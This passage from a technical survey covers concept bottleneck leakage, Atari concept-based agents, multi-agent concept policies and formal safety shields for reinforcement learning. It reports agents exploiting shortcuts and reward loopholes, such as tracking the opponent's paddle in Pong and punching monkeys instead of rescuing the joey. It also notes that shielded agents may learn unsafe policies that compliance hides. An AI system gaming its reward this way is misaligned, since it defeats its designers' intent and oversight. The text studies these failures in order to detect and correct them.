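$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

The first inequality describes *task leakage*, in which the predicted value of a concept is more informative about the label than its true value is, as with the crow and the raven. The second describes *inter-concept leakage*, in which the predicted value of one concept is more informative about another concept than its true value is. If the predicted value of "black wings" is higher for birds with long beaks, correcting it also changes the information about the beak that the label predictor receives. Parisini and colleagues built a score for each kind of leakage and found that the scores strongly predict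 how a model responds to corrections.

Havasi and colleagues define a *completeness score* for a list of concepts. It divides the information that the true concepts contain about the label by the information that the image and concepts together contain about it. A score of 1 means the concepts contain all of this information. The lower the score, the more accuracy a model can gain by leaking.

### Remedies and what they cost

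A hard bottleneck rounds each concept to 0 or 1. The crow and the raven both become 1, so the model can't distinguish them. Rounding loses little accuracy when the concept list is complete but a lot when it is short.

Rounding doesn't guarantee that the answers mean only what their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless yes/no concepts by randomly dividing the space of digit images, then trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones using the answers. Accuracy was 56% with one random concept and 78% with a hundred, compared with 59% and 92% when the predictions weren't rounded. A long list of yes/no answers can therefore identify an image fairly well even if no single answer is informative. But an auditor of a hard model can at least see every bit that the label predictor uses.

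Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why models with hard concepts are less accurate, and a fix for each. The first is that the list of concepts may be incomplete, so they add unnamed yes/no concepts that the model learns from data. A user can choose to average these out and predict from the named concepts alone. The second is that ordinary models predict each concept separately, so they can output both "fur" and "scales" for one animal. The fix is an *autoregressive* model, which predicts the concepts in order, using earlier answers to predict later ones.

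Under independent training, the label predictor would receive "yes" for every crow and every raven, so it would never learn that 0.8 means raven. The loss in accuracy grows quickly when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga measured 47.6% accuracy with 22 bird concepts.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the training objective instead. They point out that the usual concept loss requires each unit to contain its concept but lets it contain other information too. Their *minimal* bottleneck adds a penalty for the distance between a unit's value and a target of 3 if the concept's true value is "yes" or −3 if it is "no". The model converts unit values into probabilities, with a value of about 2.2 giving 0.9 and about 1.4 giving 0.8. When the answer is "yes", the penalty pulls both values towards 3. The model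 also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, which would blur most of the gap between them.

To test it, they withheld some properties from the concept list and measured how much the concept layer still revealed about them. In the table, the first number is task accuracy and the second is leakage, the share of the uncertainty about the withheld properties that the concept layer removes beyond what the true concepts remove. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm, and CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten everyday categories.

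| Training | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 99.9% / 28.1% | 73.8% / 18.5% | 77.6% / 3.8% | 91.1% / 1.4% |
| Weak penalty | 92.7% / 10.7% | 72.4% / 18.0% | 78.3% / 3.4% | 90.6% / 1.0% |
| Medium penalty | 46.0% / 6.7% | 70.8% / 18.1% | 77.4% / 2.8% | 90.1% / 0.9% |
| Strong penalty | 24.9% / 0.0% | 70.5% / 17.6% | 73.5% / 2.4% | 88.7% / 0.7% |

On MPI3D, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape. Accuracy was almost perfect with the ordinary bottleneck and fell to about a quarter when the penalty removed the leakage, so most of the original accuracy came from information that the concepts don't contain. On bird images, a medium penalty removed about a quarter of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed very little leakage and lowered accuracy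 by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains hard on such varied images.

The penalty barely reduced concept accuracy, which on birds fell from 96.3% to 95.8% at worst. Models with weak and medium penalties gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts were left uncorrected, whereas correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary bottlenecks.

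### The case for keeping leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against their method, since it came from leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can name in advance everything that will matter. A model that uses only the listed concepts must then be inaccurate, and few people will use it. He concludes that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

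He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Let $R$ be the part of the concept layer that corrections leave alone. *Sufficiency* requires

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

so that $R$ keeps everything in the image $X$ that helps predict the label and that the concepts $C$ lack. *Localisation* requires that the information each concept contributes to the label sits in the part that a correction overwrites. The crow-and-raven model fails on sufficiency, because the same number holds the concept and the leaked species, and a correction destroys both.

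To encourage benign leakage, he also trains the model on the task loss after every concept has been set to its true value, so the label predictor has to work with corrected concepts and leaked information at once. He tests this on a bird dataset with 22 concepts, using a model with 500 additional unnamed units.

The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0. He asks why anyone who calls the independent model interpretable should deny that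 the leaky one is too.

One answer is that the comparison covers only the largest weights, so it shows that the named concepts matter in the leaky model but not that the 500 unnamed units don't. The 26-point gain suggests that the unnamed units matter too. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. I think this confuses why the model chose a label with why a bird belongs to its species, which an auditor should keep separate. In a hard bottleneck, the 22 concepts fully explain the model's choice, even when it is wrong, although they can't fully explain the bird's species.

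He concedes that leakage can do harm. Some leaky models almost entirely stopped responding to corrections when the list was incomplete. He also accepts that leaked information may include misleading cues, such as a background that happens to co-occur with a species, but he treats this as a problem of neural networks in general and doesn't try to rebut it.

### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

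Four months later, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, showed that his two conditions are not enough. The paper calls a set of corrections *harmful* if the average task loss is higher with them than with no corrections. It proves that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as you like.

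Their proof uses coin tosses, but the same arithmetic works for an invented knee severity score in which a bone spur adds 1 point and a cyst adds 10. Only "bone spur" is a named concept. The model also has one unnamed unit, which is 1 if the *predicted* spur value differs from the true cyst value and 0 if they match. The label predictor combines this unit with the predicted spur value to work out whether there is a cyst.

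A patient with both a spur and a cyst has a true score of 11. The model misses the spur and outputs 0 for it. The unnamed unit is 1, meaning "different", because the spur output of 0 differs from the cyst's 1. The label predictor gets "cyst" from "no spur" and "different" and outputs 10, which is off by one. A radiologist then corrects the spur to 1, but the unnamed unit stays at 1. The label predictor now gets "no cyst" from "spur" and "different" and outputs 1, which is off by ten. If the model misreads the spur in 1% of patients, correcting every spur raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

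In this example one correction covers the whole list. In practice a model may have hundreds of concepts, and a person will check only a few. The training term for fully corrected concepts doesn't prepare the model for such partial correction. To measure the effect on bird photographs, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models with unnamed units on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

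Without any special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 slightly lowered it, but in 91.2% of the correction orders the loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections. Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more of the relevant information. This happens because a correction changes the concept but not the unnamed units, which gives the label predictor a combination that was rare or absent in training. Verghese and colleagues note that the same can happen with a complete list if someone corrects only one of two related concepts.

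Their remedy penalises the model in training whenever one more correction raises the loss:

$$\big[\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big]_+$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, $i$ is the next concept to be corrected, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Using this term together with the earlier one reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm by 93%. Accuracy was about 78% in all three versions. The share is still high, but it counts any increase in loss, however small, and the remaining increases were tiny. These are averages over many photographs, though, so a correction can still make a single prediction much worse. The random orders also differ from those a person would choose.

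### What leakage does to constraints

How much leakage matters depends on what a rule refers to. Under the hospital's rule, a model must never output the highest grade when it predicts neither bone spurs nor narrowing. A program can compare the concept answers with the grade for each X-ray and withhold any grade that breaks the rule. This works however the model arrived at the grade, so leakage does no harm as long as the answers are accurate. Proving in advance that the label predictor can never break the rule is harder, because the proof has to cover every value between 0 and 1 that counts as a "no" and every combination of values in the unnamed units.

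Benign leakage does break a rule about reasons, such as a requirement that the grade depend only on the ten listed signs, because by design it lets other information affect the grade. A hospital with such a rule needs a hard bottleneck and has to accept its lower accuracy, which it can improve only by adding concepts to the list.

If people are meant to control the model through corrections, the designer should test the corrections they are likely to make, a few at a time, as well as the fully corrected case. A separate check on the output can reduce the remaining risk. For instance, a hospital could require that marking a bone spur as present never lowers the severity score. In the cyst example, this check would flag the radiologist's correction, which lowers the score from 10 to 1.

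## Atari agents that act on objects and relations

Unlike an image classifier, which labels each picture once, an agent in a game acts many times a second, and each action affects what it sees next. Its concepts also have to describe how objects relate to one another. In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, a player can make little use of the ball's height without knowing the height of its own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues therefore extended the concept bottleneck from properties of single objects to relations between them. They tested their *Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents*, or SCoBots, on nine games for the Atari 2600, an old console whose games are the most common benchmark in reinforcement learning.

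### From frames to a decision tree

A SCoBot picks an action in three steps:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$. Each entry gives the object's type, current and previous positions, size, colour and orientation. The relation extractor $\mu$ applies fixed functions to this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the velocity of one. The action selector $\rho$ uses the resulting numbers $\Gamma_t$ to choose a joystick move $a_t$.

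Only $\rho$ learns from the game's reward. The relations are formulas, so "vertical distance from player to ball" contains only that distance. Training can't add other information to it, as it can to the learned concept values of a bird classifier.

At first, $\rho$ is a neural network with two layers of 64 units. It is trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. Delfosse and colleagues then *distil* the network, which means training a decision tree to imitate it. They use VIPER, an algorithm that runs the tree in the game, records the action the network would have taken in each situation the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to all the records so far. Running the tree is necessary because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would rarely reach.

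A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action. In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away from the skier in a given direction. An auditor can read off the conditions that lead to any action, but this only helps if the auditor knows what the numbers represent. *ReShap* (2026) also distils Atari agents into trees, but they split on 16 unnamed features from a neural network. A reader can see that feature $F_7$ was above a threshold, but not what $F_7$ is. A tree also has to be small enough to read. *ReShap* prints its trees cut to three levels, while the scores it reports are for the full trees.

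Trees also depend on the relations more than networks do. A network can subtract the paddle's height from the ball's, but a tree that receives only the two heights needs many splits to approximate "the ball is above the paddle". When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree's scores fell on six of the nine games, while the network's fell on only one.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

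The first SCoBot to play Pong averaged 17.2 points out of a possible 21, above the human reference score of 14.6. But Delfosse and colleagues read its decision tree and found that it chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

They then found that the game programs the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every ten frames, the heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide to the ball's height than the ball itself. An agent could therefore win by matching its paddle's height to the opponent's.

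To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. An agent that follows the ball should still be able to return it. The SCoBot and deep agents trained on pixels all dropped to the level of random play, which suggests that the deep agents relied on the same shortcut. Saliency maps of the deep agents hadn't revealed it, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as expected for an agent that plays properly.

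Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again, an example of *concept pruning*, fixed the problem. The new agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against the invisible opponent. There was no need to check whether retraining had removed the habit, because the opponent's position no longer reached $\rho$.

So the bottleneck made the fault easy to see and correct, but it didn't prevent it, because the agent's concepts could express the shortcut and the reward didn't discourage it. Somebody had to read the tree, notice that it made no sense, and work out why it won anyway. Pruning can also remove useful behavior. A strong player might aim away from the opponent, which the pruned agent can't do. It wins with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

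Designers can prune actions as well as concepts, and the agent then never takes a pruned action. Forbidding an action only where it is dangerous requires a shield, like the one for the submarine game Seaquest in the next section.

### Rewards for a kangaroo and a skier

Named concepts also give people a vocabulary for rewards. Delfosse and colleagues add a term to the game's own reward:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_g\, g$$

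Each $g$ is the value of a relation, and its weight $\alpha_g$ is positive to encourage it or negative to discourage it. In Pong, a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. With this reward, beginners hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving in the right direction along each floor and for going up. The agents trained with it completed the level, while the deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did not. This failure would not have been apparent from the score alone, since the unguided SCoBots averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035.

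In Skiing, the agent loses points every second and gets a large reward at the end for the pairs of flags it skied between. Such a late reward is hard to learn from. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop and stay between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. The final agents averaged −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human and −17,098 for random play. Every term in the first reward had a clear meaning, but the reward produced the wrong behaviour because the designers had left out the need to keep moving.

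These rewards are incentives and not constraints. If punching monkeys paid enough, the kangaroo would go back to it.

### Scores, training time and perfect eyesight

The table gives average scores over three training runs. The guided SCoBots had their concepts pruned by hand and, in some games, received the extra rewards.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
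| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The deep agent beat both SCoBots only on Freeway, and only slightly. Guidance didn't always help. In Boxing, the guided agent lost access to information such as previous positions and speeds, and it scored 28 points lower than the unguided one.

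The test conditions favored the SCoBots, though. All the agents trained for only 20 million frames, on a version of the games that randomly repeats the last action a quarter of the time. On an older version without the repeats, the deep agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) kept the repeats but trained a deep PPO agent for 200 million frames, and it scored 13,525 in Kangaroo and 8,588 in Asterix. The bottleneck didn't lower scores in short training runs, but these results don't show how it would affect them in long ones.

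Guided SCoBots took 7.5 hours to train on average, compared with 10.8 for deep agents. Unguided SCoBots took 12.5 hours, because the program calculates relations one after another and their number grows quickly with the number of objects. In Seaquest, pruning cut the training time from 25 hours to 9.

These times also depend on getting the objects with almost no computation. Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory instead of finding them in the picture. To simulate a less reliable detector, they dropped 5% of detections and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, on a screen where a Pong paddle is 16 pixels tall. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But this test used the neural network, not the decision tree, which may cope less well with noise because its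 action changes abruptly when a number crosses a threshold. Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones, such as a detector always missing the same kind of object.

Reading concepts from camera images is harder. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained a concept bottleneck on simulated robot tasks. It predicted concepts such as whether a mug is in the microwave, with an average accuracy of 91.9%.

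Even with perfect detection, a vocabulary of objects and distances can't describe a maze. In Ms. Pac-Man, it can't show that a ghost a few pixels away is on the other side of a wall, and it can't be used to write a rule such as "never enter a dead end with a ghost behind you." Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding concepts from path-finding methods.

### Concept policies for teams

When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can disrupt the whole team. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested concept policies in a game of tag, in which a team of robots defends a goal against an attacking team. An expert chose five kinds of concept: whether an attacker is within tagging range, which strategy the attackers are following, which attacker to chase, and each attacker's relative orientation and position.

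They compared two designs. The "hard" policy chooses actions using only the five kinds of concept. The "soft" policy has just three named concepts (range, strategy and target), plus a residual channel for everything else. During training, they pushed the residual values to be uncorrelated with the concepts. The table shows how often the defenders won, first on their own and then with a program correcting every wrong concept at every step.

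| Setting | No concepts | Soft | Soft, corrected | Hard | Hard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 55% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 55% | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 32% | 40% | 78% | 86% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation the concepts improved the agents, probably because the expert had chosen them to cover everything the task needs. The agents also received simple input, positions and velocities rather than images. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained a hard policy without orientation and position, it won only 23% of the two-against-two games. The soft policy had the same three named concepts and won 51%, so the residual channel partly made up for the missing concepts. But the soft policy's results varied widely between training runs.

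On real robots, which move differently from simulated ones, both concept policies did badly. The policy without concepts did better only because it had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever the attackers did. Correcting the concepts raised the hard policy's win rate to 95%, which suggests that nearly all its errors came from misreading the situation rather than from deciding badly what to do. Corrections didn't help the soft policy, because the information about orientation and position was in the residual channel, where nobody could correct it.

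Partial corrections could lower performance here too. Correcting only orientation and position gave the hard policy an 80% win rate on the real robots, but correcting range and target as well lowered it to 60%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the difference could be due to chance. Zabounidis and colleagues think the extra corrections made the policy worse at predicting the attackers' strategy, which was not corrected.

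Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, uses interventions to find out how agents work together. If overwriting an agent's concepts for its teammates lowers the team's score, the agents are coordinating. If overwriting an agent's concepts for itself makes little difference, that agent may be leaving the work to the others. In a game of capture the flag, one agent was affected only by changes to its concepts for its own flag and the attacking opponent, which identified it as the defender. Its teammate, the attacker, was affected by changes to its concepts for both flags and both opponents. An auditor couldn't easily learn these roles from the scores, because they are for the whole team.

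Concepts can also guide training. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to work out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward.

### Fewer labels, and concepts without any

A SCoBot's concepts come from the game's memory, and Zabounidis and colleagues took theirs from a program with access to the true values. Most real tasks have neither, so people have to label the concepts, and an agent may see millions of situations in training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of situations people need to label to 500 or fewer in three simple environments and 5,000 or fewer in Pong and Boxing, with no loss of reward.

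Their method alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, because a beginner never reaches the situations that a skilled player has to understand. In each round the current agent plays, and the program keeps a random sample of frames so that they aren't all nearly identical. Several concept predictors then label the sample, and a person labels the frames on which they disagree most. For a concept with a few possible values, the disagreement is

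$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\tilde g_i(s) = c\big],$$

which is the share of the $N$ predictors that don't give the most common answer. If three out of five say that a door is open and two say that it is closed, $\alpha$ is 0.4. Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o in place of the person, which worked in some of the environments but not in others.

Somebody still has to choose the concepts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this by picking from a list of candidates. They want to avoid merging situations in which the same action has very different value. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. For a concept predictor $g$, let

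$$\epsilon = \max_{s,s' :\, g(s)=g(s')} \; \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

be the largest difference between any two states with the same concepts. Compared with the best possible policy, the best policy over these concepts then loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in reward. This is a weak guarantee in practice, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ it allows a loss of $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. But the selected concepts matched or beat hand-picked ones in tests.

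Raman and colleagues also show how quickly prediction errors make it harder to tell states apart. If a predictor gets a concept right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, two states that differ on that concept still look different with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$. If the errors fall in the worst places, even nearly perfect predictors can give the same output for the two states that are most important to distinguish.

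Because the method selects concepts based on reward, it could drop one that is needed only for a safety rule. It might also keep the opponent's paddle in Pong, which distinguishes valuable situations from others almost as well as the ball does.

Other methods learn concepts without labels and interpret them afterwards. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) trains teams for StarCraft battles and names each learned concept after the input that affects it most, such as "enemy unit 1 tracking". Forcing a single concept on or off changed the team's play much more for some concepts than for others. *Prism* (2026) adds a concept bottleneck to an agent for the board game Go without measurably weakening it. When the agent had to play random moves in the about 15% of positions where concept 16 was active, its win rate against the program GNU Go fell from 100% to 51.8%.

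These tests show that the concepts affect play, but not that their names are right. Making random moves in important positions would lose games regardless of what those positions had in common. A rule about "enemy unit 1" would depend on a name that somebody attached after training, and concept 16 has no name to use in a rule.

### Altered games

Blüml and colleagues checked how often agents rely on shortcuts like the one in Pong. They altered Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier, and tested trained agents on the new versions without further training. Volunteers who had practised the original games improved on 13 of 15 altered ones, while the deep agents mostly got much worse. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and five of the six deep agents went from winning to losing by 13 points or more. In a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or falling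 coconuts, one deep agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0, although its way to the joey was clear.

The SCoBots lost the least of all the agents, about 20% overall, and their decision trees lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that work from objects, but most changes to gameplay still lowered their scores sharply. An agent that never receives colours can still rely on the usual positions and movements of objects.

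The choice of coordinates matters as well. In Asterix, the player collects cauldrons on several platforms, and a cauldron five pixels to the right calls for the same move on every platform. If the object list gives positions on the screen, the agent has to learn this separately for each one. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave positions relative to the player. If the whole scene moves by $d$, the shift cancels out:

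$$(p_{\text{object}} + d) - (p_{\text{player}} + d) = p_{\text{object}} - p_{\text{player}}$$

On 13 games, this raised the typical score of an object-based neural network from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. A pixel-based agent scored 0.69. On altered games, the network lost 4% of its score with relative positions and 30% with screen positions. The pixel-based agent lost only 7% on those games, but 88% when the picture was shifted. Shifting the picture had almost no effect on the network with relative positions.

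These agents also got their objects from the game's memory, and their policy is a neural network, which an auditor can't read like a decision tree. The designer has to choose the reference object by hand, and a poor choice hurts performance. In a simple chasing game, the agent caught its target 22.4 times per round with positions relative to itself and 0.7 times with positions relative to an irrelevant moving object. Relative positions also leave out where the player is on the screen, so a rule such as "stay out of the left half" can be written only if the list includes a fixed object to measure from.

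## Shields built from a coarse model of the environment

Readable objects only help people notice that a game agent has learned something bad, whereas a shield stops the agent from making a dangerous move, as long as it intervenes while a safe action still exists. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues (preprint 2017, published 2018) works out in advance which situations make a violation unavoidable and keeps the agent out of them.

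A shield's model can be much simpler than the environment because it only has to cover what the rule is about. For instance, it can leave out the reward, which the agent discovers by trial and error.

### The water tank

The main example in the paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second if the inlet valve is open, and none if it is closed. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the agent doesn't know at first, and the agent has to learn to save energy by opening and closing the valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, with one step per second, the rules are

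$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big).
\end{aligned}$$

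The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

An algorithm first translates the rules into a *safety automaton*, a simple machine that reads the observation and the action at each step and enters an error state if they break a rule. For the valve, the automaton only has to store the current setting and whether it has been in place for one, two or at least three seconds.

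The designer supplies a second automaton, which describes how the water level can change but contains no probabilities. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre a second. This automaton is an *over-approximation*, which means it must allow everything the real tank can do and may allow more.

Combining the two automata gives a game between the environment and the agent. Each game state pairs one state from each automaton. In each turn the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state. The tank's game has 602 states, presumably 100 water levels times six valve conditions, plus one state for a broken rule and one for tank behavior that the model rules out.

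The algorithm then finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. It starts with the set $F$ of all states in which the agent hasn't lost yet, and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the agent out of the set:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\,g \in W_i : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i\,\}.$$

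Here $l$ is an observation, $a$ is an action and $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the next state. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the winning region $W$, and the shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a state in $W$.

To see what this does to the tank, count in whole litres, so that 100 is an overflow. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is already too many, because 2 more may flow in. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, 96 is too many. A valve that is about to open has to stay open for three seconds, so 94 is too many and the highest safe level is 93:

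$$93 + 3 \times 2 = 99.$$

At the other end, a valve that closes has to stay closed for three seconds while up to 1 litre a second flows out. The lowest level at which it may close is therefore 4:

$$4 - 3 \times 1 = 1.$$

The agent has a safe action at both limits. At 99 litres it can close the valve, which stops the level from rising. At 1 litre it can open the valve, which lets in at least as much water as flows out.

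The algorithm derived the limits of 93 and 4 from the model and from rules that refer only to an empty tank, a full tank and three seconds. The designer didn't have to work them out by hand. With more complicated rules, people would easily make mistakes doing so.

### What the proofs guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields satisfy *correctness* and *minimal interference*. Correctness means that every run obeys the rules, whatever the agent tries, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, taking that action would create a real chance of breaking a rule, no matter what the agent did afterwards.

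Both results assume that the model covers everything the real environment can do. If the pressure in the supply pipe rises and 2.5 litres a second flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5. The game counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent, so the shield guarantees nothing after such an event. The proofs also assume that the shield receives the true water level, but a level estimated from camera images may be wrong.

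The shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model. If the real supply never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, since the level would reach at most 98.5, but the shield would still block it. A designer who is unsure about the tank can allow for a wider range of flows, which makes the guarantee more credible but blocks more actions.

### Before or after the agent's choice

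A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. For the agent, this is the same as acting in an environment where the unsafe actions don't exist. Any learning algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary environments therefore still does so with the shield, as long as the agent can see the shield's memory, such as how long the valve has been open.

A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. It works with a finished policy that can't be retrained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But the shield doesn't take the reward into account, so its replacement is an arbitrary safe action. The agent can improve on this by submitting a ranking of actions, from which the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. In the same step, the agent can update its estimates for the rejected actions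 as well as the one it took.

### Five experiments

| Task | Rules | Time to build the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid with four bombs | Don't crash; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Faster; an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the top score |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Don't crash | 0.6 seconds | Faster; found the best path only with a ranking of three actions and no penalties |
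| Car driving around a block | Don't hit a wall | 2 seconds | Faster; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | As above | Under 1 second | Same final policy, reached much sooner |
| Seaquest, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with enough oxygen and no divers on board | Not reported | None |

The shields were quick to build because their models were tiny. The car's agent received its position and heading, but its shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, had a wall within 60 pixels.

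None of these agents earned less reward with a shield. But in most of the tasks, breaking a rule also lost the agent points or ended the game, so obeying the rules helped maximize points. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much a shield reduces reward when breaking a rule would earn more points.

In Seaquest, the agent was a deep network that saw only the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator's internal state. The rule could therefore refer to oxygen even if nothing in the network represented it. But as with any checker that runs beside the policy, compliance doesn't show what the agent has learned. When the submarine surfaces in time, the agent may have learned to track the oxygen gauge, or it may ignore the gauge and keep hunting until the shield forces it up. Scores were about the same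 with and without the shield, which is consistent with either explanation.

A log of the shield's interventions would help somewhat, since frequent interventions would show that the agent hadn't learned the rule. But if the agent rarely needed intervention, the log wouldn't show why it surfaced. It might rely on a shortcut, like the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle.

Another test is to train an agent with a shield and then remove the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) did this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most experiments, agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies than those trained without one. An agent whose shield blocks every collision never collides, so it can fail to learn which moves are dangerous. Penalising the agent for blocked moves did not solve the problem. Good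 behaviour under a shield is therefore poor evidence that an agent would behave well without it.

### Allowing some risk

The water-tank shield treats everything the model allows as if it might happen at the worst moment. This works for a tank, but in Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, there may be no action that rules out being caught. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give the model probabilities and let the shield tolerate some risk. Let $p(s,a)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shield permits $a$ if

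$$\delta \cdot p(s,a) \;\le\; \min_b\, p(s,b),$$

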